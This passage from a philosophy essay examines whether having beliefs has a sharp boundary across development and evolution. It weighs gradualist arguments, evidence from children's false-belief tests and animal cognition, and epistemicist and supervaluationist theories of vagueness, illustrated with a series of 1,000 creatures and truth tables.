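McCarthy was nevertheless willing to credit thermostats with beliefs, and compared this to including 1 or 2 in the number system. These numbers are not very impressive, but arithmetic would be worse without them. He also suspected that Dennett asked for too much at once. He guessed that much more partial structures would make sense, such as a system that has beliefs but no goals.

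His argument has a gap, because a word's boundary can be sharper than its users' understanding of it. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and fool's gold was not gold even then. Belief might similarly be a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has described it correctly. In that case, psychologists could discover where it begins.

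### Evidence from children

Experiments can partly test Premise 3. Psychologists have studied how children come to understand that other people can have false beliefs. Rakoczy describes the standard test, in which a character in a story puts an object in one box and somebody moves it to another while she is away. The child has to predict what the character will do when she wants the object. Children begin to get this right at around four. The test can show whether this important belief-related ability develops gradually or all at once, but not when beliefs begin, since even a three-year-old who gets it wrong has beliefs, including the belief that the object is in the second box.

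Some psychologists think that infants already have this ability. In a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach for the empty one. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) cite this among several studies that seem to support an early start, but warn that other researchers have been unable to replicate many of them. They cite two papers from 2018 and one from 2019, each by a different group. If the infant results were reliable, more than two years would separate the first signs of the ability from success on the standard test, which would fit gradualism. Because the results are in doubt, they don't establish whether the change is gradual or sudden.

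Following individual children is more informative than comparing age groups, because an average can rise smoothly even if every child improves suddenly. Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* describes a study in which researchers repeatedly tested 52 children aged three to five. Besides the story about the moved object, they used containers with surprising contents, such as a sock in a crayon box, and asked what another person would think was inside. Nine children, some of them among the youngest, passed their first three trials, and eight of the nine kept passing at a high rate. Of the other 43, who each failed at least one of their first three trials, five later improved rapidly and then passed consistently.

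Those five children's performance did jump, but it is less clear that their understanding did. If a child's grasp of false belief grew steadily, but she needed a certain amount of it to answer correctly, her scores would still jump. An improvement that takes a week is rapid by psychologists' standards, but it still covers seven steps of the day-by-day series. Schwitzgebel (1999), in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, argues that major cognitive developments are unlikely to be instantaneous, so children must often be in between understanding something and failing to understand it. He complains that research on false belief largely overlooks this, as does research on object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

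### Evidence from animals

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) proposes two criteria for belief in other species. An animal should have mental representations, some of them with a language-like structure, and it should form, store and update them in roughly the way people do.

Two experiments with bees provide tentative evidence of abstract representation, which bears on the first criterion. In one, researchers trained honeybees to choose the picture with fewer shapes, using pictures with one to six. The bees then treated a blank picture as having fewer than one. In the other, bumblebees that had learned to tell cubes from spheres by sight alone could then tell them apart by touch in the dark. On the second criterion, researchers have found signs of cognitive dissonance in several species. In people, cognitive dissonance includes coming to like something less after choosing against it.

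These experiments do not follow any ability through time, so they don't show whether it evolved gradually or suddenly. They matter to gradualism because a species can have some of the relevant abilities without the others. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* concludes that a vast number of species probably have beliefs but that the lower limit is fuzzy, and it attributes the fuzziness to belief being a natural kind. Whether an atom is gold depends only on its atomic number, but if the paper is right, whether an animal has beliefs depends on several separable features, and an animal may have only some of them.

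Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) see a break between humans and all other species. They reviewed work on many animals, from spatial tasks in the laboratory to dominance relations in the wild. They found that other animals are very like us in learning about relations they can perceive. But only humans seem able to see that one relation resembles another when the things involved look nothing alike, as understanding an analogy requires. Even if they are right, a gap between living species does not show that there was a jump from one generation to the next, because the creatures that linked us to our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are all extinct. It is also not obvious that having any beliefs at all requires a grasp of analogy.

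### Gradual causes with sudden effects

Premise 4 is easier to attack. Even if capacities grow slowly, a first belief might appear suddenly, as ice does in steadily cooling water. Gradual growth in capacities guarantees a gradual transition to belief only if a small change in capacities never causes a jump in how close a creature is to having beliefs. Evidence that brains and abilities grow slowly doesn't show that there are no such jumps.

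An example from perception is closer to belief. People who watch a drawing of a rabbit gradually turn into a duck keep calling it a rabbit for some time, then report a duck. A 2021 experiment found that children aged four to eight switched later than adults did with the same pictures. *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change* (Stöttinger, Priewasser and Rafetseder, 2026) reports three follow-up experiments, the first on 58 children aged three to six. Because the picture changes gradually, a very small change can be enough to change a child's answer. But a child who has to name the animal can hardly give a gradual answer, and she may have wavered before she spoke.

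Gradualists can reply that freezing is sudden only compared with cooling. Ice crystals take time to form and spread, and if we divide that time finely enough, there will be moments when it is unclear whether the water has frozen. A burst of growth in a baby's brain would also last much longer than a second. This reply supports the possibility of borderline believers, but it doesn't guarantee that any of our ancestors was one. A generation is a large step, and all the unclear cases might have fallen between one mother and her daughter.

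A mutation could have produced belief suddenly. Andrews and Radenovic explain that Darwin thought traits varied continuously, so to explain the human mind by natural selection, he had to find precursors of it in other animals. In modern genetics, a new mutation can produce a mental trait with no precursors. But a child with such a mutation would still have started life as a single cell and grown a brain day by day. The mutation would not explain how she came to have beliefs as she grew, and a sharp boundary in her development would require another sudden change.

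Physicists can explain why water freezes at the temperature it does, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why a first belief should appear suddenly. One possible reason is that beliefs come only in large groups, as Davidson thought, though he denied that we can describe the stages between having no beliefs and having them.

### How much kinship proves

*Brutes believe not* (1988) objects to inferring animal belief from evolutionary continuity. It argues that evolution does not work mainly by continuities, and that even closely related species get by with very different "tricks". Ducks, for example, can estimate how many things are in front of them, but their method is much more closely tied to perception than counting is. The paper therefore denies that ducks have beliefs about number, and recommends grouping most animals with flies, which it takes to have no beliefs, rather than with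 chimpanzees, which at least appear to have belief-like states.

This is a fair reason not to infer that chimpanzees have beliefs just because they are related to us. It is a weaker objection to the argument from the series of mothers, which includes no living chimpanzees or ducks. The ducks are also an awkward example for defenders of a sharp boundary. A state that tracks number but is too closely tied to perception to be an ordinary belief about number seems like the sort of state a gradualist would expect.

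Andrews and Radenovic are more sympathetic to continuity, but they don't take it for granted either. They examine the claim that human mental faculties, being physical and useful for survival, must have evolved gradually and should have precursors in other species. They respond that sudden mutations are possible, that "mental" covers many different things, including moods and delusions that may not aid survival, and that only humans have language. They see little reason to think that belief requires language. Still, they conclude that continuity is a hypothesis to test in animals' natural and social surroundings, not a premise in an argument for animal minds. Premise 3 is also a hypothesis that needs testing, at least for the evolutionary series. Children's development gives it firmer support, because researchers can observe children as they grow but have no way to test extinct ancestors.

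### A boundary that is not obvious

Even if abilities change gradually, it may follow only that no boundary is obvious, because "clearly" can be read in two ways. If a case is clear when somebody could find out whether the creature has beliefs, the conclusion allows for a sharp boundary that nobody can find, which is what epistemicists believe in. If a case is clear when there is a fact about whether the creature has beliefs, the conclusion rules out a hidden boundary. But premise 4 then means that a very slight change never takes a creature from definitely having no beliefs to definitely having some. Epistemicists will reject that premise, since it comes close to assuming what the gradualist wanted to prove.

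Dennett considers a similar difficulty about where one species ends and another begins. Philosophy News quotes him as saying that no hidden facts could settle this, because we are already looking at the places where the boundaries would have to be. He also discusses an argument that there can never have been any mammals, since every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there have been only finitely many mammals. Something must be wrong with this argument, but biologists do not feel obliged to look for the first mammal.

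The comparison gives gradualists limited help. Biologists broadly agree about which facts matter to being a mammal, whereas philosophers disagree about which facts matter to having beliefs. Even complete knowledge of the fossil record would not refute someone who thinks that our use of the word "mammal" fixes a sharp boundary we cannot locate. But gradualists can fairly say that a hidden boundary for having beliefs would be very strange, since the woman's memory, learning and grasp of her surroundings would hardly have changed on the day she crossed it.

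## A sharp boundary that cannot be found

*Epistemicists* accept the hidden boundary that gradualists find strange. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know. On this view, a borderline believer either has beliefs or lacks them, but nobody can know which.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held this view in the third century BC, and its best-known defenders today are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, recommends it largely because it lets us keep both classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and the principle that a sentence such as "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Classical logic is simple and powerful, and both it and the principle have served the sciences well. Most other theories of vagueness have to modify one or the other.

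### The proof of a last believer

Take any finite series of creatures, numbered from 1 to N, in which creature 1 has beliefs and creature N has none. In classical logic, each creature either has beliefs or does not. The proof works backwards from the end of the series.

1. Creature N has no beliefs.
2. Creature N − 1 either has beliefs or does not. If it does, it is the last believer.
3. If it does not, creature N − 2 either has beliefs or does not, and so on back through the series.
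4. Creature 1 has beliefs, so we must reach a believer by then.
5. Therefore some creature n has beliefs, and creature n + 1 and all later creatures have none.

The proof doesn't show which creature this is. It also doesn't depend on how much neighbours differ, so it still holds if we add more creatures in between, as long as the series remains finite.

Supervaluationists accept the conclusion but deny that it commits them to a hidden boundary. Intuitionists, who do not assume that every statement is either true or false, can reject the tolerance premise without accepting that there is a last believer.

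Williamson also argues that a borderline statement cannot be neither true nor false. Suppose that "this trout has beliefs" is neither. Since it is not true, the trout does not have beliefs. But since it is not false either, the trout does not lack beliefs, which contradicts the first conclusion. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, replies that this misdescribes borderline cases. Competent speakers may disagree about them without either being at fault, so calling a case borderline should leave both answers open. Wright avoids the contradiction, but he then cannot say that the trout either has beliefs or does not, which is a step the proof needs.

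Sorensen's argument about clones adapts easily to belief. In the adapted version, two identical embryos develop at exactly the same rate, but one starts a millisecond before the other. It seems the one that starts first must become a believer first. If so, there is a moment when it has beliefs and its twin has none, although only a millisecond of development separates them. Wright answers that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. If it is vague when an embryo becomes a believer, a millisecond's lead may make no definite difference. Sorensen's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts there is a sharp boundary.

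### Why nobody can find the boundary

Williamson's explanation starts from an ordinary fact about knowledge. A woman who glances at a jar of 700 sweets can know by looking that it holds more than 300. She cannot know this way that it holds more than 699, even if she correctly believes it, because she would have believed the same thing if there had been one sweet fewer. Knowledge needs a *margin for error*, which means that the belief could not easily have been false.

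With vague words, the danger of error comes from the word's meaning. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, distinguishes two ways in which "Jack is bald" could have been false. Jack might have had more hair, or his hair might have been the same while people used "bald" for a slightly more demanding standard. Magidor, in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, explains how the second possibility is supposed to prevent knowledge. Someone may correctly believe that a borderline man is tall, but the meaning of "tall" could easily have been slightly different, and a belief she formed in the same words would then have been false. On this account, her actual belief is true by luck and so is not knowledge.

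The same would hold for "has beliefs". If a few more people had talked about what snails think, the phrase might have applied to slightly more creatures, and nobody would have noticed the difference.

We also cannot work out the boundary from how people speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, Williamson thinks the boundary depends on all of speakers' dispositions to use the word, which are too many to survey, and on an unknown function from use to meaning. He compares the result to long-range weather, where tiny disturbances can have large effects. The entry's objection is that the function must be unknowable as well as unknown, since we could recognise the right one only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. This can make the theory look like a "just so" story.

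Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, denies that all inexact knowledge needs a margin for error. She argues that Williamson's reasoning fails where the relevant quantity is the same in every situation close to the actual one. In a borderline case, the creature may be the same in all those situations. Williamson relies instead on the word's meaning varying, so his explanation depends heavily on the claim that meanings shift so easily.

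### A series of 1,000 creatures

Suppose that creature 1 is an adult human, creature 1,000 is a single-celled organism, and each creature is very slightly less capable than the one before in every way that matters to belief. Suppose also that creature 612 is the last believer, but that small changes in how people speak could have moved this boundary by up to 30 places in either direction, to anywhere from creature 582 to creature 642.

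We can know that creatures 1 to 582 have beliefs, because they have them wherever the boundary falls within that range. Creatures 583 to 612 also have beliefs and creatures 613 to 642 have none, but we cannot know either of these facts. We can know that creatures from 643 onwards have none.

| Statement | True? | Knowable? |
|---|---|---|
| Creature 300 has beliefs. | Yes | Yes |
| Creature 600 has beliefs. | Yes | No |
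| Creature 620 has beliefs. | No | No |
| Creature 620 has no beliefs. | Yes | No |
| Creature 900 has no beliefs. | Yes | Yes |
| Creature 612 is the last believer. | Yes | No |
| Some creature is the last believer. | Yes | Yes |
| If creature 620 has beliefs, so does creature 610. | Yes | Yes |

We can know the last statement because creature 610 is more capable than creature 620, and moving the boundary does not change that.

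The knowable cases end at creature 582 and begin again at creature 643, which gives the epistemicist two more boundaries, but nobody could find those either. Creature 583 is so like creature 582 that someone who knew that creature 582 had beliefs could not know that she knew it. Williamson counts this in favour of his view, because the view then predicts higher-order vagueness, which is awkward for theories with a separate category of borderline cases.

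Wright thinks the margin for error explains too little. It may explain why we cannot know that creature 612 is the last believer, but not why we also cannot know the truth that creature 605 is *not* the last. Williamson's appeal to shifts in meaning seems able to explain this. A small shift would have made creature 605 the last believer, so anyone who ruled it out would be right by luck.

Another worry is that people do not treat the boundary as a fact they merely happen not to know. A mother may be sorry to have missed her baby's first steps, but it would be odd for her to regret being asleep at the second he acquired his first belief. The philosopher Hartry Field similarly denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* suggests that this is because anyone who understands vague words knows they have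 no thresholds.

Epistemicists answer by appealing to probabilities. There are 61 candidates for the last believer, and if we spread our confidence evenly, each gets about 1.6 per cent. Someone who bet against every candidate would lose exactly one bet. In the series that follows the woman's life by the second, an unclear period of one year would contain over 31 million candidates. Treating all of these small chances as zero contradicts the proof, but it is natural to treat any one of them that way, which may be why the tolerance premise looks true. Stephen Schiffer, for example, rejects this reasoning, denying that confidence about borderline cases obeys the ordinary laws of probability.

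### Boundaries in language and joints in nature

Creatures 612 and 613 differ no more than creatures 611 and 612 do. According to epistemicists, every vague word, including "heap" and "tallish", has a boundary like this one, and nothing remarkable has to happen there. If people had spoken a little differently, the boundary would have been somewhere else, though all 1,000 creatures would have been the same.

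A *natural joint*, such as the edge of a natural kind like gold, does not move when people use words differently. Psychologists might find, for instance, that several systems in a baby's brain suddenly begin to work together, and that the baby learns in a new way from then on. This would give them a reason to say that beliefs begin there, and they could look for the same change in other species. Philosophers who argue from the nature of consciousness that there is a sharp boundary also have something like a natural joint in mind.

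Epistemicism does not predict any such discovery. An epistemicist can agree with gradualists about everything that happens in the woman's brain and behaviour, and disagree only about whether "has beliefs" has an exact boundary. So evidence that children's abilities grow smoothly does not count against epistemicism. Epistemicism also gives us no reason to expect an important difference between the last believer and the first non-believer.

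A word could have both kinds of boundary. Williamson points out that even "furze", the name of a shrub, is slightly vague, because it is unclear exactly when furze first evolved. If the change in the baby's brain took a week, psychologists could discover which week. An epistemicist would add that "has beliefs" began to apply at an exact second within that week, and that no further research could find that second.

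### What could fix the boundary

Williamson holds that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, in that its meaning could not differ unless its use did. People readily say that adults and dogs believe things, are less sure about babies and fish, and normally deny that stones do. Epistemicists add that a boundary can exist without speakers choosing it. Because of how the world is, some boundaries may be easier for a word to pick out than others. Williamson also suggests that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. On that view, if our use of "has beliefs" settles nothing about creature 613, then creature 613 has no beliefs.

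Suppose English had a simple word, "beliefless", that people applied to exactly the things they thought had no beliefs. The default rule would seem to make "creature 613 is beliefless" false too, so the creature would have to have beliefs. Williamson needs a reason to apply the rule to one word before the other.

"Believes" raises a further problem, because people's use of words consists partly of their beliefs and intentions. For example, a man calls his dog a believer because he believes it expects a walk, and he intends his wife to understand him. If facts about belief help to fix what "believes" means, and that meaning fixes who has beliefs, the account looks circular.

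The circle is only apparent, because use determines which property the word "believes" stands for without giving anyone that property. People had beliefs long before they had a word for them. If English speakers had used the word more strictly, it would have stood for a different property, but babies and dogs would have the same states of mind as they do now. Most of the speakers who give the word its meaning are also clear believers, wherever the exact boundary lies.

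Williamson's explanation of our ignorance also faces a smaller difficulty. He imagines people changing how they use a word while the things they are talking about stay the same. This may be impossible if the word is "believes" and the people are talking about one another, because a change in their use could also involve a change in their beliefs. Williamson admits that the distinction between use and the things described is hard to apply where our descriptions are part of what we are describing, and he treats it as a simplification to refine later. It works well enough for the 1,000 creatures, since nearly all of those near the boundary presumably cannot talk.

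The main objection to epistemicism is that the way people use a word seems far too rough to select one boundary. *Vague So Untrue* argues that no single property is the meaning of "red", even given how people use the word, which properties are most natural and how speakers causally interact with them. The same seems true of "has beliefs". Many slightly different properties fit everything people say about adults, dogs and stones, and it is hard to see what could make one of them the phrase's meaning.

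One of two epistemicist replies that Domosławski (2022) gives in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* is that rival theories have the same problem. If the way people use a word allows a range of boundaries, something must determine exactly where that range begins and ends, and this is no easier to explain than a single boundary. This works against anyone who believes in an exact range, but a critic can say that the range is vague too.

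The other reply is that we should trust logic more than our impressions of what the use of a word can determine. Classical logic implies that there is a last believer, so something must make it the last. The strength of this reply depends on how sure we are that classical logic applies to vague words, since much of its success has been in mathematics, where the words are precise.

Epistemicists can fairly say that imprecise behaviour sometimes has exact results, as when millions of voters with confused opinions elect a president by a majority of exactly 4,071. But election law specifies how to count the votes, and nobody has explained how millions of remarks about babies, dogs and fish determine a boundary for "has beliefs". The objection reveals a large gap in epistemicism but does not refute it.

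### Keeping the intuition of tolerance

Epistemicists usually admit that their view conflicts with the strong impression that a tiny difference cannot turn a believer into a non-believer. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that they need not admit this. When people imagine a short man growing by one centimetre, they picture him growing a little rather than by exactly that much, and judge that he would still not be tall. Watson thinks such exercises support only a general statement like "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't. The corresponding statement about belief is that creatures only slightly different from believers are believers. It fits the series of 1,000 well, because 611 of the 612 believers come just before another believer. Since it allows exceptions, it does not lead to the absurd conclusion that single cells have beliefs.

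Sorensen had made a similar suggestion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Vagueness* describes it as plausible for people new to the paradox. It is less plausible for logic students whose teacher keeps reminding them that the premise allows no exceptions. They can see that the premise must be false but still find it incredible that there is an exact boundary.

Watson's second proposal is meant for them. He keeps the claim that every statement about a borderline case is true or false, but denies that a single threshold separates the true ones from the false ones. He compares this to wallpaper that fades from black to white, printed on an old dot-matrix printer. Every point in the grey area is either black or white, but the two are mixed together, with no line between them. Watson thinks vague words are like this because people apply them erratically in unclear cases, and a word's meaning depends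 on how people apply it.

In the series of 1,000, the creatures from about 583 to 642 would then be a jumble of believers and non-believers. The proof still applies, so there would still be a last believer, but some creatures before it would have no beliefs, and there would be many more places where a believer stood next to a non-believer. Watson avoids a last case for qualities such as speed, where there are infinitely many cases between any two.

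This is harder to accept for belief than for baldness. Someone with more hair than a bald man may still be bald if the hair grows in the wrong places. But each creature in the series is at least slightly better than the next in every way that matters to belief. Watson's proposal still allows creature 604 to have no beliefs while creature 605 has some. It also allows a baby whose abilities only improve to gain and lose all her beliefs many times before she has them for good.

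## Many admissible boundaries

The way people use "has beliefs" seems too imprecise to single out one exact boundary. Epistemicists hold that it does so anyway. *Supervaluationists* conclude instead that many exact boundaries fit our use equally well, and that none of them is the real one.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. One of his examples is an invented word, "nice", for whole numbers. The only rules are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The rules do not cover 14, so nothing we could learn about it would tell us whether it is nice. But we could add a rule that made 14 nice, or one that made it not nice, without contradicting the existing rules.

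A *precisification* is a way of making a vague word exact. It is admissible if it agrees with everything uncontroversial about the word. Mahtani uses the example of "tall" as applied to male students. We could put the boundary at 177.2 cm or 177.3 cm, but not at 100 cm, because a student that height is obviously not tall. A statement is *supertrue* if it is true on every admissible precisification and *superfalse* if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither. Fine identifies truth with supertruth, so a statement can be true despite gaps in the meaning of its words, as long as it is true however we fill them.

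In the series of 1,000 creatures, suppose the last believer can be any creature from 582 to 642. Then "creature 300 has beliefs" is supertrue and "creature 900 has beliefs" is superfalse. "Creature 612 is the last believer" is true on one precisification and false on the other 60, so it is neither supertrue nor superfalse. But "some creature is the last believer" is supertrue, because on every precisification some creature is the last believer. Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden fact about which creature it is, because a different creature makes the statement true on each precisification.

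The tolerance premise is superfalse, since on every precisification some pair of neighbours is a counterexample to it. Fine suggests two reasons why people believe it anyway. First, the place where it fails seems arbitrary, although that can be so even without vagueness, as when one particular straw breaks a camel's back. Second, the place shifts from one precisification to the next, so no pair is a clear counterexample.

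### Boundaries that move together

Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". Fine argues that "the blob is pink and red" is false, whereas "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both halves of each statement are indefinite, yet the statements differ in value, so we cannot treat "indefinite" as a third truth value and calculate the value of the whole from the values of its parts. Supervaluationism explains the difference. The blob is both pink and small on some admissible ways of making these words exact, but it is not both pink and red on any.

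Fine calls such links *penumbral connections*. Some concern a single word. If a creature has beliefs, so does any creature that is more capable in every way that matters to belief. Others connect different words. On the usual view that knowing something involves believing it, "if the baby knows that the toy is in the box, she has beliefs" is true on every admissible precisification. "Knows" is vague too, and the baby may be a borderline case of both terms, but anyone who makes "knows" exact in a way that includes her must do the same with "has beliefs". "She knows that the toy is in the box but has no beliefs" is therefore superfalse, even if neither half is. Lying has a similar connection with belief, if a liar must believe that what she says is false.

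It is hard to say much more about which precisifications are admissible. Keefe's book *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) defends supervaluationism. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), Keefe requires admissible precisifications to respect penumbral connections, says little else about them, and accepts that admissibility is itself vague.

### Four systems and three standards

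Suppose there are just three admissible standards for having beliefs. On the lenient standard, a system has beliefs if it can use the same piece of stored information for several purposes. The middle standard also requires it to combine pieces of information to reach new conclusions. The strict standard requires all this and also that the system can notice its own mistakes.

Suppose also, for illustration, that a woman meets all three standards, a baby meets the lenient and middle ones, a trout meets only the lenient one, and a thermostat meets none. These assumptions give the following results, with the four systems listed in that order.

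| Statement | Lenient | Middle | Strict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman has beliefs. | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| The baby has beliefs. | True | True | False | Neither |
| The trout has beliefs. | True | False | False | Neither |
| The thermostat has beliefs. | False | False | False | Superfalse |
| The baby has beliefs or she does not. | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| If the trout has beliefs, so does the baby. | True | True | True | Supertrue |
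| If the baby has beliefs, so does the trout. | True | False | True | Neither |
| Exactly two of the four have beliefs. | False | True | False | Neither |
| The baby is the last believer. | False | True | False | Neither |
| One of the four is the last believer. | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| Whenever one of them has beliefs, so does the next. | False | False | False | Superfalse |

"If the baby has beliefs, so does the trout" is true on the strict standard because neither has beliefs on that standard, and classical logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. The baby and the trout are both borderline believers, but the table still shows that the baby is the better candidate, since every admissible standard that counts the trout as a believer also counts the baby.

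### A determinate believer with no determinate belief

Anything that has beliefs must believe something in particular. This makes possible a result that has no obvious counterpart for "tall" or "bald".

Suppose a rat has only two states that might count as beliefs. One represents that there is food behind the left door (p), and the other that a tone will follow the light (q). When the rat is hungry it runs to the left door, but it shows no surprise if there is no food there. It is startled when no tone follows the light, but its expectation of the tone never affects what it does. Suppose also that there are two admissible standards for belief. On the action standard, a state is a belief if it guides what the animal does. On the surprise standard, a state is a belief if the animal is surprised when what it represents turns out to be false. Finally, suppose a hen also has states representing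 p and q, but both guide its actions and neither ever leads to surprise.

| Statement | Action standard | Surprise standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat believes p. | True | False | Neither |
| The rat believes q. | False | True | Neither |
| The rat has at least one belief. | True | True | Supertrue |
| The hen believes p. | True | False | Neither |
| The hen believes q. | True | False | Neither |
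| The hen has at least one belief. | True | False | Neither |

The rat determinately has a belief, but there is no particular proposition that it determinately believes. If D stands for "determinately" and B(x, p) for "x believes p", then D∃p B(x, p) is true of the rat and ∃p D B(x, p) is false.

So a creature whose beliefs are all borderline need not be a borderline believer. The hen is a borderline believer, but the rat is not. A creature is a borderline believer only if it has a belief on one admissible standard and no beliefs at all on another. Every borderline believer does have at least one borderline belief, because whatever it believes on the first standard it does not believe on the second.

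The rat's situation cannot arise if there are finitely many standards and they differ only in strictness, as in the example of the four systems. Any belief a creature has on the strictest standard is also a belief on all the others, so it is determinate. Even when standards count different states as beliefs, adding another standard can change the result. A third standard might require both action and surprise. The rat believes nothing on that standard, so if the standard is admissible, the rat is a borderline believer.

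A supervaluationist who wants to keep the result needs a reason to exclude the combined standard. Such a reason is easier to find in the case of a one-year-old child than in the case of a rat, because most people are surer that the child believes something than that she believes any particular thing. If it is uncontroversial that she has beliefs, a standard on which she has none is not admissible, however reasonable it otherwise looks.

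A toad that snaps at passing flies can be interpreted as believing that there is a fly in front of it, or that there is something small and dark there. These are rival accounts of a single state, so it would make no sense to demand that both be right. The case differs slightly from the rat's, because the rat has no state that is determinately a belief, whereas the toad may have one with only its content unsettled.

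### Truths without true instances

Supervaluationists have to accept that there was a second at which the woman went from having no beliefs to having some, although it is not true of any particular second that it was the one. Weatherson calls strange truths of this kind the most obvious difficulty for the theory. Many people reject a sharp boundary because they do not believe there was any such second.

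Keefe answers by distinguishing the truth of such a statement from the truth of one of its instances. This distinction also lets her reject the tolerance premise for belief without, in her view, accepting a sharp boundary. Fine supports the distinction with an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says "John went to the bank or he did not." The whole sentence is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither half is. "John went to the bank" is false if "bank" means a place that keeps money, and "John did not go to the bank" is false if it means a riverside.

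The example shows that an "or" statement can be secure when neither half is. It is less persuasive in defending the claim about the woman, because a speaker who says "bank" normally has one meaning in mind, whereas nobody has a particular second in mind. Fine admits that it is counter-intuitive to say that a borderline man is either bald or not bald, but he accepts it because he thinks only supertruth can account for all the penumbral connections. Someone who gave up supertruth for babies and trout would also need another explanation of why "she knows where the toy is but has no beliefs" is false.

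The theory also departs from classical logic in one respect. Every law of classical logic is supertrue, but some familiar patterns of reasoning fail once the language contains the word "determinately". If "the baby has beliefs" is true, it is true on every standard, so it follows that she determinately has beliefs. Classical reasoning would then allow us to assert "if the baby has beliefs, she determinately has beliefs". But this conditional is not supertrue in the example of the four systems, because on the lenient standard she has beliefs but does not determinately have them. Keefe proposes weaker rules to replace the ones that fail, but Weatherson objects that they are too weak to prove even "if p, then p".

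### Boundaries around the borderline cases

In the series of 1,000 creatures, creature 582 is the last to have beliefs on every precisification, and creature 642 is the last to have them on at least one. There are now two sharp boundaries instead of one, so the problem of higher-order vagueness returns.

Keefe replies that "admissible" is vague, so there is no precise set of admissible precisifications and neither boundary is sharp. For example, McCarthy was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs. A thermostat is a borderline believer if his very lenient standard is admissible, and determinately has no beliefs otherwise. It may be vague which of these is the case.

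Weatherson thinks this reply fails on the theory's own terms. However we make "admissible" exact, there will be exactly one set of admissible precisifications, so by the supervaluationist's rule it is true that there is exactly one. Keefe could accept this, as she accepts that there is a last believer, and deny that any particular set is determinately the right one. But that would satisfy only people who already accept truths that have no true instances.

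Rayo (2005), in *Vague Representation*, has a different complaint about theorists who posit boundaries and then add that their own terms are vague. He compares their theories to the remark that all the bald people have left the party. If Harry is a borderline case of baldness, the remark may be true, but it won't help you find out whether he has left. Similarly, a theory whose key term is vague gives no information about the part of the series where we most wanted it.

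Adding more categories does not remove the boundaries. Bobzien (2015), in *Reply to Rosanna Keefe's "Modelling higher-order vagueness"*, considers a series with clear cases at both ends, clear borderline cases in the middle, and a group on each side of the middle that are borderline cases of being clear. That makes five groups and four sharp borders. She argues that adding further groups between them either makes little sense or leads to new paradoxes. She thinks nobody can tell that a borderline case of this kind is borderline, so there is no group of clear borderline cases that needs borders.

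Fine allows for boundaries of boundaries, without limit if necessary, but suspects that we have no intuitions beyond two or three levels. These difficulties show that supervaluationists cannot say exactly where the borderline believers begin and end. They are a weaker objection to the claim that borderline believers exist, because a creature in the middle of the unclear region would be borderline on any reasonable view of which standards are admissible.

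### Whether indecision needs believers

García-Carpintero points out that supervaluationism is a logical technique with several uses, not a theory of what vagueness is. It often goes with David Lewis's theory that vagueness is *semantic indecision*, meaning that nobody has settled which of many exact meanings a word has. MacFarlane's *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (2020) also connects indeterminacy with indecision.

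Like the epistemicist's appeal to use, this looks circular when the vague word is "believes". Only creatures with beliefs and intentions can leave a word's meaning open, so the theory seems to explain why having beliefs is vague by assuming that some creatures have them.

It does assume this, but the assumption is harmless as long as the speakers are clear cases of believers, as adult humans are. They can agree that the word "believer" applies to them and not to stones, and leave trout undecided. In the same way, the founders of a club can all be members without having settled whether their children are members too. A borderline believer also doesn't have to live at the same time as anyone who is undecided about it. If some fish that died out before there were humans would meet only some of our standards for having beliefs, it was a borderline believer.

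The first people to talk about belief would be a harder case if they were borderline believers. By lenient standards, they left the meaning of their word for belief open. By strict standards, they had no attitudes, so they neither settled its meaning nor left it open. It would be indeterminate whether their word was vague because of indecision. This is odd, but it isn't a contradiction, and it doesn't affect the word we use now.

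The circle is harder to escape if thoughts are vague as well as words. Rayo complains that most theories of vagueness deal only with public language, although pictures and beliefs can be vague too. On his account, a representation is vague if people cannot use it to sort possibilities just by following a rule and have to make a partly arbitrary decision. Any reason for keeping one possibility is about as good a reason for keeping its neighbour.

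Rayo's example is a police line-up of 2,001 men, the first with no hairs on his head, the second with 100, the third with 200, and so on. A dying witness has said that the murderer is bald. Someone who wants to help the police can sensibly rule out the hairiest men, but has to choose where to stop. Rayo thinks the same happens if the only clue is one's own belief that the culprit, Harry, is bald. The concept of belief seems to work like this too. A zookeeper has to find an escaped animal among the 1,000 creatures, and remembers only that it had beliefs. The zookeeper can ignore the single-celled organisms but must make some arbitrary choice about the rest.

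Rayo assesses theories of what words mean by how well they fit the possibilities that speakers rule out. Any choice of a single best theory would be arbitrary. For public language, he can assume that speakers have certain possibilities in mind. He can't assume this for thought, because having a possibility in mind already requires a thought with a meaning. "We are caught in a circle," he admits. He responds by asking only for consistency. Given an account of what someone's thoughts mean, we should be able to work out which possibilities she is considering, and then get back roughly the same account from the way she sorts them. This requirement rules out some accounts, but it doesn't explain how thoughts get their meanings. Rayo thinks that causal connections between thinkers and their surroundings must also matter.

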